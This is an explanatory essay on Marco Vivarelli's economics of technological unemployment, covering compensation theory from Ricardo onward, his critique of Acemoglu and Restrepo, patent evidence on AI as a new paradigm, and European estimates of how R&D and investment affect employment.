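# Marco Vivarelli on AI, past automation and employment policy

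## Why does Vivarelli doubt that markets will replace the jobs machines remove?

Marco Vivarelli is an Italian economist who studies how new technology affects employment. He directs the Department of Economic Policy at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan. His curriculum vitae (Vivarelli, 2026) lists doctorates from Pavia and the University of Sussex, where his supervisor was Christopher Freeman, a founder of the economics of innovation. In *The Economics of Technology and Employment* (1995), which has a preface by Freeman, Vivarelli argued that market forces replace only part of the work that labour-saving machines remove. Thirty years later, he and Guillermo Arenas Díaz, a colleague in Milan, applied this argument to robots and AI in *New Technologies and Employment*, which appeared as a discussion paper (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2025) and then as a longer journal article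 (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2026).

English workers broke machines during the first industrial revolution, and in the same decades economists explained why displaced workers would generally find other jobs. Vivarelli thinks the economists described real forces but overestimated their strength. Where those forces fall short, there is technological unemployment, meaning that people lose work to labour-saving technology and cannot find other jobs.

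Vivarelli's argument rests on the difference between process and product innovation. A process innovation is a new way of making the same output, usually with less labour. A product innovation is a new good or service, which may open a new market and create jobs there. Firms often acquire process innovations by buying new machinery or equipment. Economists call this embodied technological change because the new technology is built into the machine. Small and medium-sized firms in traditional industries depend on it heavily, while large high-tech firms do more research of their own.

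An invention can be both a product innovation and a process innovation. A new AI algorithm for banks is a product innovation for the firm that supplies it, which may hire data scientists, and a process innovation for the bank that adopts it, which may need fewer clerks.

### The optimists, and Ricardo's change of mind

Karl Marx gave the name "compensation theory" to economists' reassurance about jobs lost to machines. Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, summarised the theory as the claim that market forces should completely make up for the jobs lost to process innovation. In *Technology, Demand and Employment*, slides for a lecture in Florence, Vivarelli (2026) wrote that mainstream economists treat technological unemployment as an exception that arises only when production fails to grow, and otherwise hold that compensation "always occurs", a view he called a "fairy tale".

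That is an opponent's summary, and the optimists had evidence, some of which Vivarelli reports. In 1985 Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell estimated that a 10% fall in the ratio of real wages to productivity goes with roughly 9% more demand for labour in Britain (an elasticity of 0.9), and they ruled out technology as a cause of British unemployment. Four years later Nickell and Kong studied nine British industries and found that in seven of them demand was elastic enough for technical progress to add jobs overall. But their price equation was based on the assumption that firms pass every cost saving on to customers, which is one of the points in dispute.

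David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, was also an optimist at first. He reasoned that if stocking-makers could make four times as many stockings but people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But he thought the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to make something else.

In 1821 Ricardo announced that he had been wrong about machinery, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 goes on wages and £7,000 is invested in buildings and tools. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so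 he is as rich as before. But after he spends his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half of what he had before. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo did not want anyone to stop the use of machines. He wrote that inventions come gradually and that cheaper goods make it easier to save. He expected the new savings to eventually fund as many jobs as before, and warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. Vivarelli therefore quotes him on both sides of the argument, as the famous doubter and as an early source for the idea that capitalists reinvest the profits from machines.

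### Four ways to replace a lost job

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz list four market responses, called compensation mechanisms, that may offset the jobs lost to process innovation: new machinery, lower prices, new investment and lower wages. Much of their argument is about the conditions each one needs in order to work.

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in 1803 that building machines gives work to the people whom machines displace. Marx replied that a machine is profitable only if it takes fewer people to make than it replaces. Machine-makers also adopt labour-saving methods. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give the example of robots producing robots in *Innovation and employment in the era of artificial intelligence*, their short version for general readers, published by IZA World of Labor.

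Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz put most weight on scrapping. A firm that buys a machine to expand adds to the demand for machines and for people to run them, but a firm that replaces an old machine with a better one may need fewer people without expanding. In that case, they write, there is no compensation at all. Building the new machine takes workers, but so would building a replacement of the old type, so the order need not add jobs. Vivarelli's contribution to Pianta and Vivarelli, in *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization*, gives the example of telephone networks, where the move from electromechanical to electronic switching brought dramatic cuts in staff.

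He also holds that scrapping is the usual case. In *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, Vivarelli (2011) supports this with a 1982 book by Freeman, Clark and Soete, which is an old source for a claim about how firms invest today.

Lower prices are a more plausible way to replace the lost jobs. Process innovation cuts the cost of each unit, competition forces firms to pass the saving on, customers buy more, and firms hire to meet the demand. The number of jobs this restores depends on how much of the saving reaches customers and on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

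A hypothetical firm employs 100 workers, and wages make up 60% of its unit cost. A new process lets 80 workers make the same output. Labour cost per unit falls by a fifth, so unit cost falls by a fifth of 60%, or 12%. For simplicity, suppose the firm initially sells at cost, the new process needs no costly equipment, and demand has a constant elasticity $e$. If the price drops to a fraction $p$ of its old level, the firm needs $80 \times p^{-e}$ workers.

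| Saving passed on to customers | Elasticity of demand | Price (was 100) | Output (was 100) | Workers (were 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 88 | 114 | 91 |
| All | 1.75 | 88 | 125 | 100 |
| Half | 1.75 | 94 | 111 | 89 |
| None | Any | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With an elasticity of 1, the price cut restores 11 of the 20 jobs. If wages were the firm's only cost, the price would fall by the full 20% and an elasticity of 1 would restore all 20. Here the price falls by only 12%, so the break-even elasticity is about 1.75. If customers receive only half of the saving, it rises to about 3.6, which is high for most products.

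Even in the row that ends at 100, the firm's recovery is poor evidence about the whole economy. At an elasticity of 1.75, customers spend about 10% more on this product than before, and unless their incomes have grown, that money comes out of other firms' sales. Where demand is inelastic, by contrast, customers have money left over, and spending it may create jobs elsewhere.

John Stuart Mill raised a related problem in 1848 when he argued that dismissed workers lose the wages they used to spend. In the illustration, the 20 workers earned £12 of every £100 the firm took in. Customers who buy the old quantity at the new price save the same £12, so their extra spending power only offsets what the workers lost. It adds no new demand until the workers find another income.

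Lower prices also bring in fewer orders when demand is weak, because firms that expect bad times put off spending. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz add that process innovations keep coming, so a mere delay in spending is enough to produce persistent unemployment. If each year's machines displace 1% of the workforce and a displaced worker needs two years to find a new job, about 2% of the workforce is out of work at any moment, even though every individual eventually finds one. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz call this unemployment structural, though an optimist could call it frictional.

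Another reason is oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. These sellers need not cut their prices by as much as their costs have fallen. The last two rows of the table show what happens to jobs when prices fall by less than costs.

Savings that a firm doesn't pass on to customers become profit, which can pay for new plant and new jobs. In the half-and-half case, the firm's extra profit equals the wages of about 11 workers. If it spent the whole sum on hiring, and had useful work for the new people, employment would return to 100. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz object that this works only if firms reinvest all of the profit immediately. Cautious firms postpone investment, and those that do invest may buy more labour-saving equipment, in which case only part of the money goes to wages. Marx had already made this last point, arguing that as capital accumulates, a growing share of it goes into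 machines rather than labour.

The remaining argument is that unemployment should push wages down until firms find it worth hiring again and shift back towards methods that use more workers. Vivarelli objects, following John Maynard Keynes, that lower wages also reduce total spending, and employers who expect fewer sales hire fewer workers whatever the wage. The argument also assumes that firms can freely replace machines with workers. Vivarelli belongs to a school that regards technical progress as cumulative and hard to reverse, and on that view few firms would remove an automated line because wages had dipped. Freeman and Soete, whom he quotes, thought small temporary wage cuts "extremely unlikely" to reverse the long-term trend towards saving labour.

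His 2007 and 2011 surveys included two more mechanisms. One is new products, which he considers the most powerful offset. The other is rising incomes. When strong unions win workers a share of the productivity gains, the workers spend it, which creates jobs. He thinks this worked well in the 1950s and 1960s but has weakened since, as labour markets became competitive again.

A shortage of skilled workers can block all of these mechanisms at once. In the Florence slides, Vivarelli gives the example of an economy that employs 60 skilled and 60 unskilled workers. New technology doubles output per worker and requires two skilled workers for every unskilled one, so employment drops from 120 to 60. Lower prices and higher incomes then raise output by half, and employment recovers to 90. It can't rise further because all 60 skilled workers now have jobs, so extra demand alone cannot help the 30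 unskilled workers who are still unemployed.

### Italy and the United States, 1960–1988

Vivarelli admits that these mechanisms and obstacles are compatible with almost any outcome, depending on how large each one is. He tried to measure them in his 1995 book.

Prices, wages, investment and employment all affect one another, so a single equation would mix up causes and effects. Vivarelli wrote a system of simultaneous equations covering the direct job losses from process innovation, the compensation mechanisms and the obstacles to them, and the jobs created by new products. He estimated it by three-stage least squares, using national time series for Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. This method replaces the variables determined within the system with predictions from outside variables, then uses correlations between the equations' errors to make the estimates more precise.

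Lower prices were the most effective compensation mechanism in both the United States and Italy. The American economy leaned towards product innovation, and technology and employment rose together. In Italy, process innovation prevailed, and the compensation mechanisms could not make up for the labour it saved. Vivarelli attributes the American result to new products, so his pessimism about compensation is compatible with a good outcome for jobs.

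In 2000, Simonetti, Taylor and Vivarelli applied the same model to the United States, Italy, France and Japan, using data for 1965–1993. Lower prices were again effective in replacing lost jobs, and so were rising incomes, especially in Europe until the mid-1980s. Falling wages mattered in the flexible American labour market, and new products created jobs to a significant degree only in the United States, the technological leader of the period.

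The 1995 study is limited evidence on its own. It covers 29 years in two countries, and Vivarelli himself says that it "tentatively" represents and estimates the effects. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz say of national studies in general that economists lack good measures of technology for an entire economy, and that shifts between industries can make the results unreliable or even uninformative. Using American data, Sinclair found strong support in 1981 for the wage mechanism and none for the price mechanism, nearly the reverse of Vivarelli's ranking. Vivarelli's later surveys report which mechanism worked best and whether the overall effect on jobs was positive or negative, but they don't give the share of lost Italian jobs that markets failed to replace, so "partial" compensation could mean that markets replaced a tenth of them or nine-tenths.

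Other national studies are similarly divided. Whitley and Wilson simulated the British economy twice in the 1980s. In their first study, compensation more than covered the initial job losses, with over half of it coming from lower prices. In the second, for 1985–95, it offset 280,000 lost jobs but left a net loss of 288,000. Feldmann's 2013 study of 21 industrial countries, which measured innovation by patents, found that technological change tends to raise unemployment but that the effect does not persist in the long term. This supports the optimists' view of the long-term outcome and Vivarelli's view of the transition.

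### Acemoglu and Restrepo's version

The best-known recent account of automation and jobs comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can perform. Automation has a displacement effect when machines take over tasks from people. They argue that a productivity effect works against this, because automated goods get cheaper, so households are in effect richer and buy more goods and services of all kinds. Capital accumulation adds further demand for labour, as does a reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

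Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz regard most of this as the classical theory under new names. Displacement is the direct effect of process innovation. The productivity effect corresponds to lower prices, capital accumulation to new investment, and reinstatement to new products and industries. They argue that the classical objections therefore apply as well. The productivity effect depends on competitive markets and responsive demand, and capital accumulation depends on firms reinvesting their profits promptly.

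One of their two complaints about the model itself is that it leaves out the difference between product and process innovation, and so leaves out the jobs that new products create. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that they themselves match reinstatement to new products. The match is loose, though, since a new task can appear in the making of an old product, and a new product may need hardly any labour.

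Vivarelli's other, more fundamental objection is that technology has a momentum of its own, so lower wages would do little to slow automation and would mostly depress spending. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, firms automate when labour is expensive relative to capital, so lower wages should slow automation noticeably.

It is doubtful that Acemoglu and Restrepo really neglect the obstacles to replacing lost jobs. In 2025 Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cited them to support the caveat that institutions and markets can weaken the offsetting forces, but by 2026 Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz were writing that the Acemoglu-Restrepo framework largely neglects such failures. The Florence slides describe Acemoglu and Restrepo as optimists about the long run, yet the pair's own study of American labour markets from 1993 to 2014 found that robots displaced low-wage workers. Both sides accept that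 machines displace people but disagree about what economists can assume will happen in the years that follow.

Vivarelli argued in 2011 that popular writing about the "end of work" underestimates the opportunities for compensation, while economists sometimes forget that compensation can be partial and depends on time and place. He and Arenas Díaz hold that an economy needs competition, optimistic expectations, and production methods in which labour and capital can readily substitute for each other for the compensation mechanisms to work properly. They concluded in 2025 that compensation is always at work, but that nobody can assume in advance that it will reabsorb all the workers whom technology displaces.

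## Does he think AI is a break with earlier technologies?

Vivarelli thinks AI is probably a new kind of technology, though he has wavered on this. He has more consistently held that economists should judge its effect on jobs by the reasoning they first applied to the machines of the industrial revolution. People alarmed about AI usually claim both that it is a new kind of technology and that it will affect jobs in a way earlier technologies did not, but either claim could be true without the other.

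Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee gave the best-known warning about technology and jobs in books published in 2011 and 2014. In *Technology and Employment*, slides for a workshop in Ferrara, Vivarelli (2019) summed up their view as "This time is different". They blamed the job problems of those years on a "Great Restructuring", driven by the exponential growth of computing speed, rather than on the recession. Vivarelli added that service workers were no longer safe, and cited Frey and Osborne's prediction that 47% of occupational categories were at high risk of automation. The 47% was actually a share of American jobs, and it measured what machines might become able to do rather than how many people would lose their work.

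Vivarelli used the pessimists' broad picture to criticise mainstream economists, who he thought combined long-run optimism with a narrow focus on robots in car factories, but he did not adopt the pessimists' conclusion. The workshop honoured Giorgio Lunghini, an Italian economist who had written in 1995 that no theory of compensation was tenable any longer. Vivarelli quoted that line, but in his closing slide he kept to his milder view that compensation can work but can also be obstructed. Lunghini's remark also shows that economists were rejecting compensation well before the current wave of AI.

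### A new paradigm, or more of the digital revolution?

Economists of innovation describe how new a technology is using terms that come largely from a 1982 article by Giovanni Dosi. A technological paradigm is a dominant set of core technologies and problem-solving methods, and a technological trajectory is the normal, cumulative path of progress within a paradigm. Faster chips and cheaper memory are steps along a trajectory, while electricity and the internal combustion engine, which led to mass production, changed the paradigm. The present paradigm is based on information and communication technologies (ICT), first computers and later the internet.

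In *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm*, Vivarelli and three co-authors (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2024) ask whether AI is starting to break away from ICT. They accept that AI grew out of ICT and depends on it, but note that its core capability is making predictions, whereas computers compute and the internet manages information. They also reason that patent records should reveal a new paradigm by showing inventors outside the old paradigm's industries, young firms displacing established ones, and the technology prompting inventions in other fields. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further innovation in this way.

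They looked for these traces by searching the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for AI keywords and matching the results to company records. They found 23,915 applicants, including firms and universities, that sought at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. These applicants filed about 101,600 AI patents, counting all filings for the same invention as one. The yearly number rose from 2,372 to 14,205.

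| AI patents and applicants | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patents from core ICT industries | about 50% | about 35% |
| Share from services outside core ICT | about 12% | 36% |
| Share from the year's top 50 applicants | about 50% | under 30% |
| First-time AI applicants, as a share of the year's total | just above 55% | almost 70% |
| Average age of applicants at first AI patent | 19 years | 12 years |
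| Median staff at first AI patent | about 150 | about 80 |

The figures on newcomers start in the mid-to-late 2000s, because the team needed several earlier years to establish who was new.

ICT companies' share of AI patents fell from half in 2000 to 35% in 2016, but the number they filed rose roughly fourfold, from about 1,200 to about 5,000, as others joined them. The whole fall in share came from manufacturers of computers, electronics and electrical equipment, while ICT services held steady at around 11%. Education, which is mostly universities, went from 3% to 8% of AI patents, and research and professional services from 7% to 11%. This is good evidence that more kinds of organisation invent AI, but weaker evidence that AI had spread through the everyday work of banks, shops and hospitals, because patent records don't show who uses a technology.

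The fall in the top 50's share of AI patents may partly reflect the growing number of applicants, since a fixed number of leaders will usually have a smaller share of a much larger group. The top 50 were 6% of those filing AI patents in 2000 and less than 1% in 2016. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that a top-50 applicant filed about 15 times as many AI patents as the average applicant outside the top 50 in 2000 and about 40 times as many in 2016, so the leaders' relative lead grew even though their combined share fell.

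However, applicants often changed places in the AI patent rankings. The correlation between their rankings in successive years fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.1, while for their other patents it stayed near 0.85. Damioli and colleagues found the same contrast within the top 50, so it isn't just noise from small applicants with one or two patents each.

Applicants founded since 2000 accounted for 55% of AI patents by 2016, compared with only 25% of the sample's other patents. Their share was bound to rise, as hardly any of them existed at the start, but the gap between the two figures suggests that young applicants had an advantage in AI. However, some of them may be old firms in a new legal form, because the founding date can be the date of an organisation's latest consolidation.

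The team studied 10,624 applicants that filed their first AI patent between 2003 and 2013. These applicants filed an average of 24.4 non-AI patents each in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after it, a rise of 78.7%. Over the same decade, the average three-year rise in non-AI patents across the whole sample was 5.9%.

These applicants may have filed more patents because their research was expanding, not because AI made them more inventive. A firm whose research is expanding is likely to file more patents of every kind, including its first AI patent. Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of what the same applicants would have done without AI. The top tenth of applicants, ranked by earlier patenting, filed about 80% of the additional patents, while the bottom three-quarters, which had filed almost none before, added an average of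 half a patent each. The authors infer that a firm needs considerable research experience before AI can help much with its other inventions.

Their company database has limited coverage of the United States, though they checked by hand and found the American leaders they could think of, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. A bigger problem is that the data stop in 2016, before generative AI. The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) reports that American filings for AI patents have increased at least tenfold since 2015. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counts 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025. That is more than the study found in 17 years, though the two counts use different definitions.

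According to a footnote in the study, new paradigms tend to bring radical new products, while progress along an established trajectory consists mostly of process innovation and small improvements. This is the most important difference for Vivarelli's purposes because he regards new products as the most powerful offset to lost jobs. On his theory, a new paradigm should therefore be better for employment than a continuation of the old one. People who say "this time is different" usually mean nearly the reverse. The study lacked the data to test whether AI patents lean towards products or processes, so it doesn't show whether AI has this advantage.

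### How sure is he?

The working paper concluded that AI "may indeed generate a paradigmatic shift". In the journal version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025) added a weaker alternative, "or, at least, a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm". The addition is sensible, but it makes the published conclusion compatible with either answer to the question in the title.

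Vivarelli had also co-written a paper that took the opposite view. In *Automation and related technologies*, Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2022) mapped American patent applications in robotics and AI published from 2002 to 2019. They concluded that the new knowledge was "strictly linked to the previous technological paradigm" and was not a technological revolution. They found it considerably pervasive, though "not impressively widespread". The later study cites this paper as support for continuity.

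The two findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Santarelli and his co-authors included robotics, used American applications and emphasised what the new knowledge builds on. The later team studied only AI, but worldwide, and emphasised how the population of inventors was changing. A technology can draw nearly everything from its predecessor while still moving away from it. The later team also concedes that paradigms often become clear only in retrospect.

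Vivarelli's recent papers are less cautious. In 2025 he and Arenas Díaz wrote of "the current new technological paradigm" as a settled fact. *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities* (Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli, 2026) states that AI "represents a new paradigm" and cites, among other sources, the 2025 patent study, which said only that it "may".

### AI as a method of invention

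The 2026 paper adds another kind of evidence. It examines whether AI is a "method of invention", an idea that the economist Zvi Griliches developed in 1957 from the case of hybrid corn. Breeders had found a technique for producing new varieties that was worth far more than any single variety. If AI is similar, it should make research more productive, so firms that use it should find research more profitable and spend more on it.

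Arenas Díaz and colleagues used a survey of Spanish manufacturers. They counted a firm as an AI user if it had adopted at least one of four technologies, even at an early stage: machine learning or big data, computer vision, language processing, or self-guided vehicles. About 22% of the 1,015 firms were AI users in 2018. The team then compared the 2022 innovation spending of firms similar in size, industry, region and staff education.

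Firms that used AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest in research and development (R&D) and about 9 points more likely to buy innovative equipment. AI use had no clear link with research that firms bought from outside. Large firms accounted for most of the pattern. For firms with up to about 72 employees, the estimates were positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The authors say, rightly, that their data do not allow causal claims. They did not control for the firms' research spending before 2018, so firms that already did a lot of research may simply have adopted AI early. The four-year gap in the data helps little, because 218 of the 225 firms that used AI in 2018 still did in 2022, and only 10 others had started in between. Comparing 2018 users with 2022 spending is therefore almost the same as making the comparison within a single year.

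If the link is causal, AI could raise or lower employment, because a method of invention can help firms develop new products or find ways to do without staff. In high-tech industries, AI use went with more R&D, which Vivarelli associates with new products and new jobs. In low-tech industries, it went with more equipment purchases, his usual indicator of labour-saving process innovation. That indicator is imperfect here because the survey variable includes equipment bought to improve products.

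### Many inventors, few spenders

Patent data up to 2016 show that the AI field was becoming more open to newcomers. Yet in 2025 Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz called the concentration of AI research and patenting in big technology companies "extremely worrying" and wanted antitrust policy to counter it. They did not explain how their concern fits with the falling concentration that Vivarelli and other co-authors had reported five months earlier.

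One explanation is that patents are a poor measure of who controls AI. Counting patents gives a start-up's minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough, and it leaves out data, computing power and access to customers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each invest tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it in AI, and few of the thousands of small applicants in the patent study could compete with spending on that scale.

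Alternatively, the field may have changed since 2016. In the theory behind the patent study, entrepreneurs flourish while a paradigm is young, and large established firms take over as it settles into a trajectory. Damioli and colleagues noted the concern that AI needs unusually large amounts of capital, which could concentrate markets further. If large firms have already taken over, AI may have been a new paradigm even though it has lost the openness to entrepreneurs that was part of the evidence for it. Concentration matters for jobs because dominant suppliers are under less pressure to pass on AI's cost savings as lower prices.

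### Machines that can do any job

After reviewing the classical compensation mechanisms and their obstacles, Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz say briefly that this framework is "still a proper benchmark" for AI's effect on jobs. They do see a difference in reach, because earlier automation destroyed jobs mainly in manufacturing, while AI can also save labour in finance, trade and retail. That matters because services took in many of the workers whom factories no longer needed. In their account, this changes how much compensation the economy needs, but not the mechanisms themselves.

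D'Orlando, an economist at the University of Cassino, objects in *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI* that the mechanisms depend on an assumption nobody used to question, that machines cannot fully replace people. He grants that the theory worked for earlier industrial revolutions, when machines made workers more productive but still needed them. He then imagines "androids" that can do every task a person can do and that produce more for each euro of rent than a person does for each euro of wages, at any wage a person could live on.

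Under these conditions nearly every mechanism fails because androids do the new work. Lower prices bring in more orders, and firms rent more androids to fill them. Reinvested profits pay for androids. Androids also build the new machines and make the new products. Even public spending creates work only for androids.

That leaves lower wages. In standard theory, each extra machine is worth a little less to the firm than the one before, while the remaining workers become more valuable, so eventually it pays to hire people again. D'Orlando's androids do exactly the same work as people, only $\alpha$ times as fast. Adding more of them reduces the value of an extra android and an extra worker in the same proportion, and the gap never closes. If an android costs $w$ an hour, a firm will hire a person only at

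$$w_L = \frac{w}{\alpha}$$

Suppose an android costs €20 an hour and works ten times as fast as a person. To compete, the person must accept €2 an hour. If that is below subsistence, nobody takes a job, which D'Orlando calls full unemployment.

By the same formula, a person who was just as slow could earn €20 an hour if androids were scarce and cost €200 an hour. Full unemployment therefore requires machines that are cheap and plentiful as well as capable. D'Orlando's formula also uses a single $\alpha$ for all work. But if androids were ten times as fast as people at accounting and only twice as fast at nursing, people could still find work as nurses at wages well above those for accountants, as long as androids were not too cheap.

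D'Orlando presents this as a thought experiment and says that complete substitution may never happen. In an earlier article, he went further and called long-term mass unemployment "rather likely". In both, he argues that reassuring studies of past technologies are irrelevant because "today's data cannot disprove a phenomenon that will happen only tomorrow". That is true, but today's data cannot support his scenario either. His argument shows that economists should study full unemployment but gives little indication of how probable that outcome is.

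Vivarelli's framework can accommodate the scenario more easily than D'Orlando suggests, because the classical arithmetic still works for AI. The hypothetical firm in the previous section, whose wages are 60% of its costs, recovered all 100 jobs after a new process cut the workers needed for its original output to 80, given an elasticity of demand of 1.75. If AI instead cut that number to 5, at negligible cost, the price would fall by 57% and sales would more than quadruple, but the firm would still employ only about 22 people. If machines could do all the work, the firm would employ no one, however much its sales grew.

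In that case, the conclusion Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz drew in 2025, that compensation is always at work, no longer holds. Vivarelli's familiar objections are that lower costs may not lead to more spending, because sellers may keep the savings and customers or investors may hesitate. D'Orlando objects that the extra spending may no longer employ people. Vivarelli's reliance on new products is the most vulnerable to this objection, because the evidence for it comes from decades when making new products required people. His general reply, that economists must measure the outcome and cannot deduce it, is good while some of the work still requires people, but it offers little guidance about a point at which none of it does.

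In another respect, Vivarelli's argument is the more worrying of the two, because it does not depend on androids. In the earlier illustration, 1% of the workforce lost their jobs each year and took two years to find new ones, so about 2% were out of work at any time. If AI displaced 5% a year and the search still took two years, about 10% would be out of work, even if everyone displaced eventually found a job that no machine could do.

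## Does AI create enough new jobs, and is Europe placed to gain them?

Vivarelli expects AI to create jobs mainly in firms that develop and sell it, and to remove them mainly in firms that use it. He and Arenas Díaz doubt that the gains will match the losses. He sees a further problem for Europe. Most of its economies specialise in traditional industries, where he and Mariacristina Piva, a colleague at the Cattolica, found no sign that research spending adds jobs.

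### Suppliers and users

Economists call the industries that supply a new technology upstream and those that adopt it downstream. When a bank buys an algorithm from a software firm to save on wages, the same sale leads the firm to hire data scientists and the bank to need fewer clerks.

A firm that buys AI to save wages will pay less for it than the wages it saves, which limits how many jobs the sale can create upstream. Suppose an algorithm saves a bank the wages of 200 clerks who earn €50,000 each, or €10 million a year. The bank might pay the supplier €6 million. If the supplier spends half of that on data scientists at €100,000 each, it hires 30 people. Any further jobs must come from the other compensation mechanisms, such as lower bank charges that leave customers with more to spend. The limit does not apply to AI that households buy for its own sake, because those sales don't depend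 on saving wages.

Farming is an older example. Dosi, Piva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Embodied and disembodied technological change* that tractors, fertilisers and harvesters were new products for the firms that made them and new processes for farmers. Over two centuries, farm productivity rose enormously and farm employment fell just as dramatically.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz call the job gains among AI suppliers "limited in magnitude and scope", and write that hiring data scientists would "hardly compensate" for factory jobs lost to robots. This is their expectation, and they acknowledge that economists still need studies comparing the jobs AI creates among its providers with those it removes among its users. They say some studies find the losses "massive", but the forecasts they cite estimate what machines could do, such as Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI could automate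 about a quarter of jobs in the United States and the European Union. They also suggest that the largest effects may come in developing countries, where chatbots could replace call-centre workers, but few studies cover those countries.

### New products and the ones they replace

New products create jobs when people buy them in addition to what they bought before, which economists call the welfare effect. The substitution effect counteracts this when new products take sales from old ones. Smartphones replaced cameras, music players, fax machines and some computers. Compact discs displaced vinyl records, and digital files then displaced compact discs, so much of the work of making each format replaced work on the previous one.

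The net effect on jobs depends partly on how large a share of household budgets the new product takes and how much more of it people buy as they grow richer. Firms that develop new products often also find cheaper ways to make things, so a successful new product may need fewer workers than the one it displaces. AI can also replace services that people perform. A household that pays for an AI tutor instead of a human one has bought a new product, but its spending supports less human work.

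Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz judge that cars created far more work than home computers did, or than AI has "at least so far". One reason, according to Dosi and colleagues, is that computers and related products do not seem to have driven consumer demand as strongly as cars and household appliances did after the Second World War. Neither team gives figures for the comparison. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cite a 1987 book, too old to cover the internet, and a 2020 article, too old to cover generative AI. Dosi and colleagues also note that the ICT industries have absorbed workers at the highest rate, so computers' weak effect on consumer demand is only part of their effect on jobs.

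### Research spending and new machines

Vivarelli has used European industry data several times to test whether product innovation adds jobs and process innovation removes them. In 1996 he and two co-authors found both effects in Italian manufacturing, and two later studies cover many more countries. Piva and Vivarelli (2018), in *Technological change and employment*, studied manufacturing and services in 11 countries from 1998 to 2011. They used R&D spending as a proxy for product innovation, and investment in buildings and equipment as a proxy for embodied technological change. They estimated how each industry's employment varied with each type of spending, controlling for output, wages and the previous year's employment. Because firms often decide on hiring and investment together, Piva and Vivarelli used earlier values of these variables to help separate cause from effect.

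Dosi, Piva and colleagues (2021) covered 19 countries from 1998 to 2016 and separated upstream from downstream industries. The upstream group includes pharmaceuticals, electronics, machinery, telecommunications and programming. The downstream group includes food, textiles, cars, shops and banks. They also divided downstream investment into expansion and replacement, because Vivarelli holds that firms which merely replace old machines create no offsetting jobs. In their model a firm scraps an old machine when

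$$p < \delta\, w\left(\frac{1}{A_{\text{old}}}-\frac{1}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

where $w$ is the yearly wage, $A$ is yearly output per worker, $p$ is the price of the new machine per unit of yearly output, and $\delta$ is the number of years in which the owner wants the money back. Suppose a worker costs €40,000 a year and makes 1,000 units on the old machine or 2,000 on the new one. The wage cost per unit falls from €40 to €20, so an owner who wants the money back within three years will replace the old machine if the new one costs less than €60 per unit of yearly output.

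In this model, lower wages delay the purchase of new machines. This result is closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's view than Vivarelli's criticism of them suggests, although lower wages never lead a firm to bring back an old machine.

The table converts both sets of estimates into the change in employment associated with a 10% rise in spending. Piva and Vivarelli's figures are for employment in the same year as the rise, and Dosi and colleagues' are for the following year.

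| Industries | 10% more R&D | 10% more investment |
|---|---|---|
| All (Piva and Vivarelli) | +0.05% | −0.10% |
| Low-tech (Piva and Vivarelli) | No clear effect | −0.12% |
| Medium-tech (Piva and Vivarelli) | +0.17% | +0.12% |
| High-tech (Piva and Vivarelli) | +0.25% | No clear effect |
| Upstream (Dosi and colleagues) | +0.10% (weak evidence) | Not estimated |
| Downstream (Dosi and colleagues) | Not estimated | Expansion: +0.05% (weak evidence); replacement: −0.61% |

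These effects are small, but they accumulate because each year's employment depends heavily on the last. Piva and Vivarelli's estimates imply that a permanent 10% rise in R&D would eventually raise employment by about 0.7%, and a permanent 10% rise in investment would lower it by about 1.4%. Both figures are very uncertain because a slight change in the estimated carry-over from year to year would alter them greatly. When Piva and Vivarelli used accumulated stocks of research and capital instead of yearly spending, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

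The largest number in the table, the loss from replacement, is also the least certain. Dosi and colleagues had no data on the machines that firms scrapped. They instead used depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of existing equipment, and acknowledged that tax and accounting rules can inflate it. Their preferred method gives the 0.61% loss, but another method, which controls for lasting differences between industries and countries, gives a loss close to zero.

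Neither study measured AI, but Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz use the work of Dosi and colleagues as a benchmark to infer that AI and robots should bring significant job losses downstream and weaker job gains upstream. This assumes that adopting AI affects jobs in much the same way as replacing a machine does.

### Growing firms in shrinking industries

Studies of individual firms are more encouraging. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cite a review of 35 studies that found innovation generally had a small positive effect on employment, with wide variation. Most firm-level studies of robots, mainly from France, Spain, Canada and Germany, also found job gains, but studies of whole industries found that robots reduced employment, especially among low-skilled workers.

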